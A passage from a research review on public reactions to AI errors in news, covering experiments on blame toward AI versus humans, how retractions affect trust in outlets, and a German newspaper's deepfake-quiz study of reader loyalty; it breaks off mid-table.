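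Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, tested the two explanations together. In their first experiment, 541 American adults read about a failure by a human or an AI. In one story, a patient died two weeks after brain surgery by a veteran surgeon or an "AI Robot Doctor". In another, a jury of twelve people or an AI jury ruled against the reader, who was suing a thief over stolen life savings. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated how fair the treatment or verdict was, how consistently the doctor or jury had performed, and how much control they had over the outcome.

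Participants judged the AI more harshly, giving it an average fairness rating of 2.28 compared with 2.72 for the humans. The gap of 0.44 points is about a third of a standard deviation. Jones-Jang and Park then estimated how much of it ran through each belief. This kind of analysis multiplies the effect of the AI on a belief by the effect of that belief on fairness. The parts add up as follows:

total effect (−0.44) = through consistency (−0.10) + through control (+0.03) + everything else (−0.37)

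Both mechanisms worked in the predicted direction. People thought the AI had performed less consistently, which lowered their ratings, and thought it had less control, which raised them slightly. The effect of low control only just counts as a finding, because its confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.06. Most of the gap in ratings came from something else, perhaps a belief that it is wrong to let a robot perform brain surgery or decide a lawsuit.

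The experiment's measure of expectations also has a problem. Participants rated the AI's consistency after reading about the failure, and Jones-Jang and Park took low ratings to mean that the failure had violated high expectations. But someone who had expected little from a robot surgeon would also give it a low rating after the patient died.

Their second experiment addressed this by varying the expectations directly. Its 599 participants read about losing a lawsuit or failing to get a job after an interview, with either a human or an AI making the decision. Some read that experts had put their chance of success at 97%, and others at 50%. At 50%, people judged the human and the AI about equally fair. At 97%, they judged the AI significantly more harshly, while the odds made no real difference to ratings of the human.

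This is better evidence for the expectations theory because Jones-Jang and Park randomly assigned who had high hopes. However, the 97% described the applicant's chances of getting the job, not the AI's reliability. A strong candidate whom an AI rejects may suspect that it missed something a person would have seen. That would produce the same result even if the candidate had never considered AI especially consistent. No comparable test varied how much control the AI had, so the evidence for the theory about control rests on the first experiment's small effect.

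The expectations theory suggests that news errors would most upset users who thought assistants didn't make things up. In the AOP survey, 37% did not realise that AI tools can fabricate information or sources, rising to around 45% of people aged 45 to 54. Still, a wrong news summary is far less serious than a death or a lost job, and Jones-Jang and Park acknowledge that the stakes may explain some of the harshness they found. They also measured fairness, which is only loosely related to blame, because a reader can find a verdict unfair without deciding whose fault it was.

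Experiments that measure blame directly have not settled whether people generally judge machines more harshly than humans. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews earlier work in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, judged AI and humans about equally in health care, and blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision in farming. A result from one field may therefore not apply to journalism.

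### Where the blame goes next

If people see AI as lacking control, they have to blame someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom people blame when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had contributed to accidental harm, such as a leaked manuscript or lost data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

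In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. In the second, some of this share often "leaked" to the user or the victim instead of passing to the company, in 27% to 73% of cases depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. The method matters because some increase in the other parties' shares is unavoidable. Suppose a juror gives the company 50% of the fault, the user 20% and the AI 30%. Removing the AI and keeping the other two in proportion gives the company 71% and the user 29%. The user's share rises nine points, although the juror's view of the user's fault relative to the company's has not changed.

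It is worrying that jurors shifted some of the blame to the victims in these cases, because a newspaper named beside a false claim resembles those victims in some ways. But the jurors had to shift their blame away from the machine, whereas ordinary readers can keep blaming it, as did the 20% who blamed "the technology" in the BBC and Ipsos study.

People also blame the user. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms. In one scenario, a person writes a social media post based on inaccurate news from an AI system. Over the first six scenarios, the user's average rank was about 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the developer and 2.2 for the AI, where 1 means most responsible. The differences are small, since random ranking would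 give each an average of 2.0. One of the six scenarios also described a deliberate misinformation campaign, which must have made the user rank as more responsible on average. News outlets were not among the options.

Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI as humanlike would change these judgements. Participants read several pages about AI that used either humanlike language, such as how models "think", or plainer wording. The wording made no meaningful difference to the rankings. The results were about six to seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. A news report that describes what a chatbot "thought" is therefore unlikely to shift much blame onto the chatbot, at least after a single reading.

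Some users divide the blame for an AI system's mistakes among its code, its developers and the company. Many participants made this distinction in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise. An apology from the chatbot may not satisfy someone who thinks the company is responsible.

People can also receive more blame for a mistake when they work with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to one particular human. That person's score was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was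 an AI than when it was another human. This happened even when participants imagined being that person, although people usually prefer to blame others.

Part of the reason was that participants thought the AI had less autonomy. In the second experiment, this belief accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that having an AI partner added to the human's score. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind, such as whether it could tell right from wrong, did not explain the effect. In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility, giving themselves an average of 48.

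This finding applies most naturally to newsrooms, where a reporter works with a tool and could have checked its output, as the New York Times editors said of the reporter behind the Poilievre quotation. An outlet that an assistant misquotes never worked with the assistant, but readers may not know this. Someone who sees the BBC's name above an AI summary could easily assume that the BBC supplied or approved it, and would then have a reason to treat the BBC as the human member of the team.

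Carro and Lagnado's own experiments suggest that people blame whoever made the harmful choice. In their stories, someone's bank account is hacked with the help of an AI system. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts, participants gave the user an average blame score of 87 out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user told the AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, the AI scored 74 and the user 50. Summarising the news is more like the second case, because the user asks what happened and the assistant selects the sources and words the answer. This would make readers more likely to blame the assistant, although participants may have seen intention in the hacking, which a garbled summary lacks.

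When the story also mentioned the AI's developer, participants judged the developer to be an important cause of the harm. This reduced how much they saw the user as a cause, but not how much they saw the AI as one. A news outlet might similarly benefit from naming the company behind a faulty summary, as the BBC did when it complained publicly about Apple's false alert. This is a guess, because none of the people in the stories was a publisher whose work the AI had misreported.

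## Whether the outlet that published the error loses trust

People trust a news organisation less when they learn that it published something false, but in the best experiment on the subject the drop was small. The error in that experiment did not involve AI. It is harder to say whether an AI error reduces trust in an outlet more or less than a reporter's error does, because the closest comparisons concern companies that sell things like cars and investments.

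### What a retraction does

The experiment in *The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, was based on a real reporting failure. Shehroze Chaudry, a Canadian, had told a New York Times podcast that he had been an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS, and had told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) a somewhat different story. Both organisations later retracted their reports. The team, led by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, built the experiment around the CBC because Americans know it less well than the Times and have weaker opinions about it.

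The 2,862 Americans in the final sample came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people are paid for small online tasks. They scrolled through a mock Twitter feed in which the CBC reported the executioner story, then rated how accurate the claim was and how much they trusted the CBC to report the news "fully, accurately, and fairly", each on a four-point scale. Each person then saw one of five versions of a second feed, chosen at random. One group saw nothing more about the story. Another saw the CBC retract it, and a third saw an outsider ask why the CBC had published such an unreliable source. The last two groups saw both tweets, in opposite orders. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

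The table gives the differences from the group that saw nothing more.

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, question first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction was very effective at correcting people's beliefs about the claim. Among people who saw no correction, 63% thought the claim at least somewhat accurate, compared with 19% of those who saw the retraction and 53% of those who saw only the outsider's question. The retraction lowered trust by 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to one person in nine lowering their rating by one step.

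With about 550 people in each group, simply comparing the groups would have given a margin of error of about 0.11 points, as large as the effect. The researchers had also asked about the CBC before the second feed, so they could adjust for each person's earlier answer, which roughly halved the margin.

The paper's title suggests that correcting an error reduces trust, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the correction from the effect of learning that there was an error. People in the comparison group saw the same false story and trusted the CBC more, partly because they didn't know anything was wrong with it.

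### Whether an outlet does better by keeping quiet

In Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023), Nyhan argues that an outlet gains nothing by leaving others to expose its error, since "you're going to take the hit anyway" and the audience ends up less well informed. He is clearly right about the audience but only partly right about the outlet, because the retraction lowered trust in the CBC by about 0.05 points more than the outsider's question did. The paper does not test that gap directly, but its other comparisons imply a margin of error about as large, so the gap may be due to chance. People who saw the question and then the retraction also trusted the CBC 0.08 points less than people who saw only the question, a difference too large to put down to chance.

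On these numbers, an editor who cared only about trust would keep quiet. Retracting lowers trust by 0.11 points, and by another 0.06 if an outside critic joins in. If the chance that someone exposes the error is one in two, retracting lowers trust by 0.14 points on average and keeping quiet lowers it by 0.03. Silence becomes the worse choice only if exposure lowers trust by more than 0.28 points, nearly five times the drop from the critic's question.

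That could easily happen with a real error. The outsider in the experiment only raised a doubt, and most readers' beliefs did not change. Showing that a politician never said the quoted words, as a reader did with the Poilievre quotation, is much stronger evidence of an error. Readers may also resent a cover-up more than the error itself, but the experiment did not test this because no group learned that the CBC had known about the mistake and said nothing.

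The study's results may also not carry over to an outlet's regular readers. Most participants had little experience of the CBC to weigh against a single bad story, while a long-standing subscriber has years of it, which should soften the loss. But corrections reduced trust in the CBC most among people who trusted the mass media most, and such people probably make up much of a newspaper's paying audience. They also started with more trust to lose. The researchers took their last measurement minutes after the retraction, so nobody knows whether the loss would have lasted a week.

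### What readers say about admitted mistakes

Many journalists expected corrections to raise trust. The American Press Institute advises newsrooms that "corrections are a good thing". Dan Gillmor, one of Nyhan's co-authors, had predicted in a 2010 book that audiences would "believe you less but trust you more". He told Nieman Lab's readers that the result was a disappointing surprise.

Surveys gave some support to this hope. Freitag and colleagues cite Swedish and Dutch research in which people said they valued news organisations that admit mistakes, and viewed errors somewhat more favourably if the outlet corrected them. But the Swedish survey, *Do Not Stand Corrected*, also found that people had little tolerance for errors. Its press release, on the science news service idw, suggests that open corrections could strengthen trust among people who already trust the media a great deal, though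 the differences were small. In the American experiment, trust fell furthest among these people. People may approve of corrections in general and still think less of an outlet when they read one.

An earlier experiment by Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord, the Swedish researchers who also ran the survey, found neither the hoped-for gain in trust nor a dilemma. According to Freitag and colleagues, Swedes who read a news item with a correction trusted it no more than those who read one without. The correction concerned the cost of a water park, so readers may not have cared. Two reactions may also have cancelled out, with some readers disappointed by the mistake and others impressed by the honesty. I expect a corrected weekday in an AI-written roundup to have similarly little effect on trust, and an invented quotation to have an effect closer to that of the ISIS story.

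To measure how admitting an error affects trust, researchers would have to tell everyone about the error and show only half of them the outlet's admission. The closest available comparison is between people who saw only an outsider's question and people who also saw the retraction that followed. The retraction lowered trust, but the question had convinced few people, so for most people who saw the retraction, it was also the first firm news of the error.

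Some of the lost trust may have little to do with the outlet's conduct. In two Chilean experiments with 1,472 people, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks also lowered trust in news, especially when they debunked a claim that suited the reader's politics. Fact-checkers usually correct other people's claims, so some readers may be reacting to the discomfort of a correction rather than to evidence of bad reporting.

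### The missing comparison between AI and human errors

No experiment appears to have shown readers the same news error, told half that AI made it and half that a journalist did, and then measured trust in the outlet. Such a study would also need two groups who see the story without the error, because readers who learn of an AI error also learn that the outlet uses AI, which alone can reduce trust. *AI in the newsroom* (2026) reports that 1,261 Germans trusted a fictional outlet less when generative AI produced its news than when trained journalists did, even though there was no error.

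The quantity to measure is

extra loss = (trust before an AI error − trust after it) − (trust before a journalist's error − trust after it),

where "before" means the ratings of the groups that saw no error. Suppose an outlet staffed by journalists scores 5.0 without an error and 4.6 with one, while an outlet that uses AI scores 4.5 and 4.1. A study with only the two error groups would find the AI outlet half a point behind and might conclude that readers punish AI errors more. In fact the error cost both outlets 0.4.

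The study would need about 3,100 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of trust of 0.1 standard deviations. Estimating the difference between two losses takes about twice as many people per group as estimating one loss. Asking about trust beforehand, as Nyhan's team did, would reduce the number needed considerably.

### The case that a faulty tool excuses the outlet

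Readers who see the error as a technical fault may think no worse of the people who run the newspaper. The best evidence for this comes from marketing research. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) ran experiments in which a company harmed its customers or offended the public, and varied whether an algorithm or an employee was at fault.

In one experiment, 403 people read about an investment company. When nothing had gone wrong, they liked it equally well whether it relied on algorithms or on employees. When an error had lost customers money, they liked the company more if an algorithm rather than an employee had made it, by over half a standard deviation. In another experiment, 157 participants could donate some of their $1.50 pay through an electronics retailer that had run a charity campaign calling Covid-19 "the Chinese virus". They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm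 had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi argue that people see an algorithm as less able than a person to intend and act, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and judge the brand somewhat less harshly. In a study of a car recall, however, these beliefs accounted for only about 0.13 of the 0.42-point difference in attitudes.

The leniency also had limits, and most of them apply to generative AI. It disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, Charles, and when customers had interacted with an algorithm that picked clothes for them. It also disappeared when participants read that Twitter's faulty algorithm used machine learning, meaning that it learned from past data. When a university wrongly rejected Asian American applicants, people were more lenient towards an algorithm that had used the wrong test scores, but harsher towards one that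 had misjudged the applicants' personalities.

A language model learns from data and writes like a person. Summarising a politician's views, the task that went wrong at the New York Times, is also more like judging a personality than reading a test score. If the pattern holds for news, readers might be somewhat lenient with an outlet over a transposed number but not over a distorted summary.

Another reason to doubt that the leniency carries over is that a newspaper sells accuracy, while a carmaker's software can fail without showing that the company is careless with the truth. Srinivasan and Abi measured general liking for a brand, and a reader can like a newspaper while doubting its quotations.

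Evidence from customer service suggests that people would blame an outlet at most slightly less for an error if AI made it. In a survey described in YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors*, 76% of people said companies should be accountable for errors by their customer service staff, and 79% held them responsible for wrong information on their websites. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports a figure of 71% for AI chatbots.

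In three experiments on bad service, Huang (2021) found that people were less willing to complain to others about a failure by an AI recommendation system than about one by an employee, though they blamed the firm as much and were just as dissatisfied. Few complaints after an AI error may therefore not mean that readers have forgiven the outlet.

### The case that AI makes it worse

An AI error may make readers doubt a newsroom's checking in a way that an ordinary mistake does not. Even a careful editor cannot easily tell that a reporter misheard an interview. But a quotation from a public speech is easy to check, so if a paper prints one that an AI tool invented, readers may conclude that nobody checked it.

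Some made-up numbers show how much the cause of an error could matter. Suppose a reader thinks an outlet is equally likely to be careful or careless. Misheard quotations appear in 5 of every 10,000 stories at careful outlets and 10 of every 10,000 at careless ones. Quotations invented by AI appear in 1 of every 10,000 stories at careful outlets and 10 of every 10,000 at careless ones. After seeing a misheard quotation, the reader should think it 67% likely that the outlet is careless. After seeing one invented by AI, the reader should think it 91% likely, even though the false sentence could be the same in both cases.

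Studies of people who review AI output give this suspicion some basis. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), participants found fewer errors in a workplace document when they believed that a named AI "employee" had written it, and they felt less accountable for the errors they missed. Wang and colleagues followed student journalists who performed faulty AI lines on camera, even though doing so meant reading the lines aloud.

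People may judge machines harshly because the machines fall short of their expectations, and this could also affect trust in an outlet that publishes an AI error. The University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms* describes research in which people rated automated news as less credible than a journalist's, and the researcher suggested disappointed expectations as the reason. The research was done before chatbots became notorious for inventing facts. Readers who now expect AI to make things up may instead be angrier with an outlet for using a tool it should have known was unreliable.

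Nyilasy and colleagues described bank teams to participants, who assigned extra responsibility to an AI's human teammate even for a filing error. The human's responsibility score rose by 11 points out of 100, compared with 14 for falsified or irresponsible lending. Most AI errors in news are closer to the filing error, so the result suggests that people would still hold the journalist responsible for trivial mistakes. The researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

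In a version of Srinivasan and Abi's car recall scenario, participants liked the company less after it promised more managerial supervision of its manufacturing than after it promised more technological supervision. This suggests that an algorithm's error doesn't worry people because nobody checked its work, since a promise of more human supervision should then have reassured them. Perhaps they wanted a software fault fixed with better software. News readers might react differently, since they already expect an editor to read every story.

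The use of AI may not itself affect how much trust an outlet loses. Across three studies, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed whoever had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines to the same degree. For a newspaper, the relevant norm would be that someone checks quotations before publication. An outlet that breaks its own rule on reviewing AI output would then lose about as much trust as one that skips its fact-check of a human writer's work.

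On balance, I think a newspaper probably loses at least as much trust over an AI error as over the same error by a reporter. The leniency in the marketing experiments depended on the algorithms seeming mechanical, and the tools newsrooms now use don't seem that way. This is a judgement about which evidence applies to news, and a single well-designed experiment on news could overturn it.

### What circulation figures can show

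Real scandals are an imperfect guide to lost trust because it is hard to work out why readers cancelled their subscriptions. In 2014 the Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's leading newspapers, retracted its reports on a man named Yoshida, who claimed to have taken women by force from the Korean island of Jeju to provide sex for Japanese troops. iMediaEthics' *Japanese Newspaper retracts 'Comfort Women,' Fukushima, & Nintendo stories* (2014) reports that the paper had run at least 16 articles on his claims since 1982 and retracted them after interviewing about 40 elderly islanders and finding no evidence for his account.

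The Asahi's circulation fell 17%, from 7.96 million in 2010 to 6.57 million in 2016, according to the encyclopedia article *Asahi Shimbun*. The drop is hard to attribute to the retraction alone, because sales of Japan's national dailies were already declining before the scandal, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Yoshida affair was also one of three scandals that hit the paper at about the same time, and the rival Yomiuri and Sankei newspapers were among the paper's critics, according to The Japan Times' *Is the Asahi a scapegoat of nationalist media* (2014).

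The usual remedy is to compare the Asahi with its competitors, which face the same long decline. But these competitors were trying to win over its readers. Tansa's *Burying Japan's Nuclear Secrets* describes flyers about the affair from the Yomiuri and the Mainichi, both with toll-free numbers for new subscribers. Suppose 100,000 households left the Asahi because of the scandal and half of them moved to the Yomiuri. The gap between the two papers would change by 150,000, and a researcher who treated that change as the Asahi's loss would overstate the loss by half.

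Surveys that track trust in individual news brands avoid this problem. If everyone in a country saw a retraction and reacted as Nyhan's participants did, the share of the public that trusts an outlet would fall from 50% to about 45%, a drop that a survey of 2,000 people could detect. Most AI errors reach far too few people to cause a detectable drop.

An error that several papers buy from the same supplier offers a better test. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer both ran a syndicated insert whose summer reading list recommended books that did not exist (PRNEWS, *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert*, 2025). A freelancer had used AI to write it. Researchers could compare weekly cancellations at these papers with those at similar papers that had not bought the insert. Papers that rely on syndicated inserts may already be in worse financial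 shape, so the researchers would need to check that cancellations in both groups had followed similar trends beforehand. They would also measure only the combined effect of the error, the publicity and the papers' apologies, and could not tell how readers would have reacted if the freelancer had invented the books himself.

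## Whether distrust spreads to journalism as a whole

The Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer both ran a list of invented books. People who read neither paper may still have concluded that no newspaper checks this kind of content any more. Or they may have valued their own paper more because it hadn't run the list.

No experiment appears to have shown people an AI error at one outlet and then asked how much they trust other outlets. In most of the closest studies, people learn about convincing fakes or other misinformation, which threatens news outlets from outside. In another, people read that the media had misreported a crisis, but the mistake did not involve AI.

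### A quiz for readers of a German newspaper

The most informative study took place at the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a respected Munich daily with about 260,000 printed copies and 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, had the idea while reading about deepfakes before an election. He told Nieman Lab that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable" (reproduced in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*). He ran the experiment with two other economists and Felix Hagemeister, a data scientist at the paper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) contains the main results, and conference slides of the same title (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) give a fuller account.

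Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the paper invited people to take a short quiz, emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up to 1% of visitors to its website. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say, for each pair, whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they came from.

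People who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while those who took the geography quiz got 88% right. Everyone then rated how problematic they found disinformation, from 0 to 6, and how much they trusted six news sources, from 0 to 3.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, even though most people were already near the top of the scale. It also lowered trust in all six sources: SZ, the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, the tabloid Bild, X, Instagram and TikTok. The fall in trust is given as 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and about 0.05 in the slides, probably because they summarise it differently. Trust in each source fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, but an index combining all six fell by 0.09. An average of six ratings varies less from person to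 person than a single rating, so the same drop in points is a larger fraction of its standard deviation.

The loss for SZ itself was tiny. Its average rating was 2.91 out of 3 among people who took the geography quiz and about 0.02 points lower among those who took the AI quiz. That is equivalent to one reader in fifty lowering their rating by one step.

### What the readers did next

The study is unusual because the researchers could also see what about 6,000 of the participants did on SZ's website. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits than the comparison group. They averaged nearly five visits a day, so this is about one extra visit every nine days. *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price, 2025), a summary for a publishers' trade body, reports that the increase lasted more than two weeks. The slides support this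 only weakly, because from the sixth day onward the difference could have been due to chance.

The effect on subscriptions took longer to appear. After two months the groups hardly differed, but after five months the AI quiz group was 1.1 percentage points more likely to still subscribe. By then, about 4% of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of the AI quiz group, which Campante and colleagues describe as a one-third drop in cancellations. They estimate that this drop would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

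This estimate rests on a gap of only about 37 subscribers in a sample of 6,158. The quiz probably did keep some people subscribed, but the margin of error runs from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so the true benefit could be as small as a quarter of the reported one or nearly twice as large.

People's stated willingness to pay did not predict their behavior. On average, the AI quiz did not change how much people said they would pay for a subscription, although Price reports a 3.5% rise among those who struggled most with the quiz. Researchers who asked only about trust and willingness to pay would have concluded that the quiz slightly harmed the newspaper.

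The researchers also tested other explanations for the extra visits, such as readers coming back for more articles about AI or following social media links to the quiz. But the AI quiz group did not click on more AI articles, and the extra visits did not come through social media. The group did not read more sports coverage. They seem to have read more political and economic news, though the increase was clear only among people who usually read little about politics. This is roughly what one would expect of readers who had become more worried about being misled.

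In February 2026, a follow-up survey of 1,683 people, a different sample from the original, found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the sources. The slides present this as a longer-run result, which suggests the change in attitudes wore off, but a comparison of different samples is weak evidence for that.

### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and each outlet gives them a noisy signal of what happened. The signal's variance measures how far the outlet's reports tend to stray from the truth. Readers want an outlet less when its variance is higher.

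Generative AI makes every outlet less accurate, because fake pictures and documents can fool any newsroom. In the model it adds an amount Δ to the variance of an ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet catches some of the fakes, so its variance rises by less:

ordinary outlet: new variance = old variance + Δ

trustworthy outlet: new variance = old variance + αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1

An α of 0.1 means that the outlet keeps out nine-tenths of the damage. Its reports are still less reliable than before, so it is sensible for readers to trust it a little less. But its competitors' reports have lost more reliability, so people who still want to know what is going on have a stronger reason to choose this outlet.

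This example uses invented numbers to show when the trustworthy outlet gains. Suppose a newspaper has a variance of 1 and its only rival, a gossip site, has a variance of 4. Suppose also that readers divide their attention in proportion to one divided by each outlet's variance, as a statistician would weight two independent measurements. The newspaper then gets 80% of their attention. Now suppose AI fakes arrive, with Δ equal to 4.

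| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Rival's variance | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Newspaper catches none of them | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| Newspaper keeps out half the damage | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| Newspaper keeps out nine-tenths | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

The newspaper becomes less reliable in all three situations with fakes, but it gains readers' attention only in the one where it avoids nine-tenths of the damage. If fakes add the same amount of noise to both outlets, the newspaper loses much of its lead, because the extra noise matters more to an outlet that had little to begin with. Under this rule for dividing attention, the newspaper must avoid more than three-quarters of the damage to gain attention, so being only somewhat better than the gossip site at spotting fakes is not enough.

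The example also assumes that people spend as much time on news as before. If the fakes made them so weary that they spent a tenth less time on it, the newspaper's 85% share would be about 77% of the original total, less than the 80% it started with. A general loss of interest can therefore cancel out even an excellent outlet's gain.

In extensions of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on catching fakes and how much to charge. Better outlets invest more because they have more to protect, and can then raise their prices, while weaker outlets have to lower theirs. More misinformation gives a sufficiently trustworthy newspaper more market power.

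The trust ratings are a poor test of the model. Trust in Bild and Instagram fell by more than twice as many points as trust in SZ, as the model would suggest, but trust in TikTok fell by about as much as trust in SZ. Among the participants whose visits the researchers could track, ARD and ZDF lost twice as much trust as SZ, while X lost hardly any. X had little trust to lose, since its average rating was about 0.25 out of 3.

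The model fits the rise in visits better, but so does another explanation. Both quizzes came from SZ, but only people who took the AI version learned that fakes are hard to spot and saw their newspaper paying attention to the problem. Some of the extra loyalty may therefore be a response to what looked like a useful service. If so, a warning from somebody else would increase loyalty to SZ less.

### How far the result applies

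Almost everyone in the experiment already trusted SZ about as much as the scale allowed, so these readers had an obvious source to turn to when pictures online became suspect. Even within this group, the heaviest readers accounted for the extra visits, and the quiz did not change how often light readers came. The researchers had no firm expectation about this before the experiment, and in the trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, Campante (2025) describes the direction of such differences as ambiguous.

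The data also cannot show whether journalism as a whole gained, because the researchers tracked visits to SZ but not to other news sites. The extra reading may have replaced reading on competitors' sites. Someone without a newspaper subscription might respond to the same quiz by reading less news of any kind.

The most important limit in applying this result to AI errors is that nothing in the quiz suggested SZ had ever published a fake, so readers had no reason to doubt its ability to catch fakes. If they had learned that one of the fake pictures came from SZ's own front page, they might have reacted in the opposite way.

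The same team has since run a much larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). In September and October 2025, the team divided about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three groups. It emailed one group an article and quiz on recognising deepfake videos, emailed another a different SZ story, and sent the third no email. The registration lists no results yet. With about 50,000 people in each group, the trial should measure the effect on cancellations about four times as precisely. It will not show who benefits from such a warning, because every participant is again on SZ's mailing list.

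### When the news warns about AI

In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation* (2025), Dobber, Hameleers and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam expected warnings about AI fakes to help journalism in general. They started from truth-default theory, which holds that people assume what they hear is true until something makes them suspicious. They reasoned that a warning could make readers suspicious and unsure what to believe, and that readers would then turn to journalists because journalists check their facts.

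In June 2023, 658 Dutch adults each read one of six articles in the style of Nu.nl, a popular news site. Five were about generative AI: one was alarming, one stressed what society could lose, one stressed what it could gain, one played down the threat, and one was neutral. The sixth, read by the comparison group, was about older workers in the labour market.

Both negative articles lowered trust in journalism. On a seven-point scale, the alarmist article reduced it by 0.44 points (about 0.37 standard deviations) and the article about losses by 0.35 points (about 0.29). The other three articles had no clear effect. None of the articles changed how much people valued checking and independence, or whether they planned to read or pay for more journalism.

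Participants also looked at four captioned news pictures, two made with AI, and said whether each was real and how certain they were. Those who had read the warning articles were about as certain as everyone else. Dobber and colleagues think people may have stayed in a suspicious mood and applied it to all information, without separating journalism from the rest.

Another possibility is that the loss of trust was a reaction to sensational reporting and had little to do with AI. The warnings were themselves news articles, so readers who found the alarmist one overblown had a reason to think less of the journalists who wrote such things. This explanation fits the article about losses less well, since it was milder but had nearly as large an effect.

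The evidence is also weaker than the size of the effects suggests. Each article had only about 110 readers, and the margin of error puts the loss of trust from the alarmist one anywhere between 0.12 and 0.75 points. Neither warning lowered trust significantly more than the neutral article about AI did. People also judged the four pictures before answering the questions about trust, which could have made them think of journalists publishing fakes by mistake. Dobber and colleagues reply that all six groups saw the pictures and only two lost trust, but the pictures may have had more effect on people who had just read a warning.

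These results are more compatible with those from SZ than they seem. Trust fell in both experiments. The gain at SZ was in behaviour, whereas Dobber and colleagues asked people about their plans to use journalism, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The increase in visits to SZ was about 0.02 standard deviations, so their study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

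Research on misinformation in general has found the result the Dutch team had hoped for. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, asked 2,118 Americans how much they trusted various news sources. Half were first asked how closely they were following news about political misinformation. This reminder alone raised trust in print news and lowered trust in news on social media. It also reduced people's estimate of the share of print news that is misinformation, from 30% to 28%.

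The likely reason is that Americans already blamed social media for misinformation. Thorson analysed more than 800 articles about misinformation in four major outlets and found that they mostly blamed social media. The reminder worked just as well when it did not mention social media, so people seem to have made the connection themselves. In a small follow-up with 240 people, 58% of those who had read headlines about misinformation mentioned professional standards, such as checking sources, when explaining which news they trust, compared with 45% of those who had read headlines about elections.

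People may find it harder to decide whom to blame for AI fakes than for false rumours on Facebook. Those rumours have plainly bypassed the editors, but an AI-generated photograph could fool a newspaper as easily as a social media user, and newsrooms also use AI themselves. Thorson asked about newspapers, television and social media side by side, which invited comparison and may also have made print look better. Dobber and colleagues asked about journalism as a whole, so people had nothing to compare it with.

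### When the media get a story wrong

An experiment in the United States came closer to testing the effect of an error from within journalism. Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Fake News!*, asked whether people who think the media spread falsehoods would turn to AI for news instead. In December 2024 they had 637 adults read a short story about a health crisis in Greenfield, a fictional town. In each version, either traditional or social media had reported the crisis accurately, got it wrong by mistake, or lied about it. A comparison group read about Greenfield's harvest festival. Everyone then rated how often they intended to get news from various sources in the coming week, from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days).

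The table shows the average answers of the people who read about traditional media and of the comparison group.

| Story | Intended use of traditional news | Intended use of AI for news |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest festival | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| Media reported accurately | 3.50 | 2.57 |
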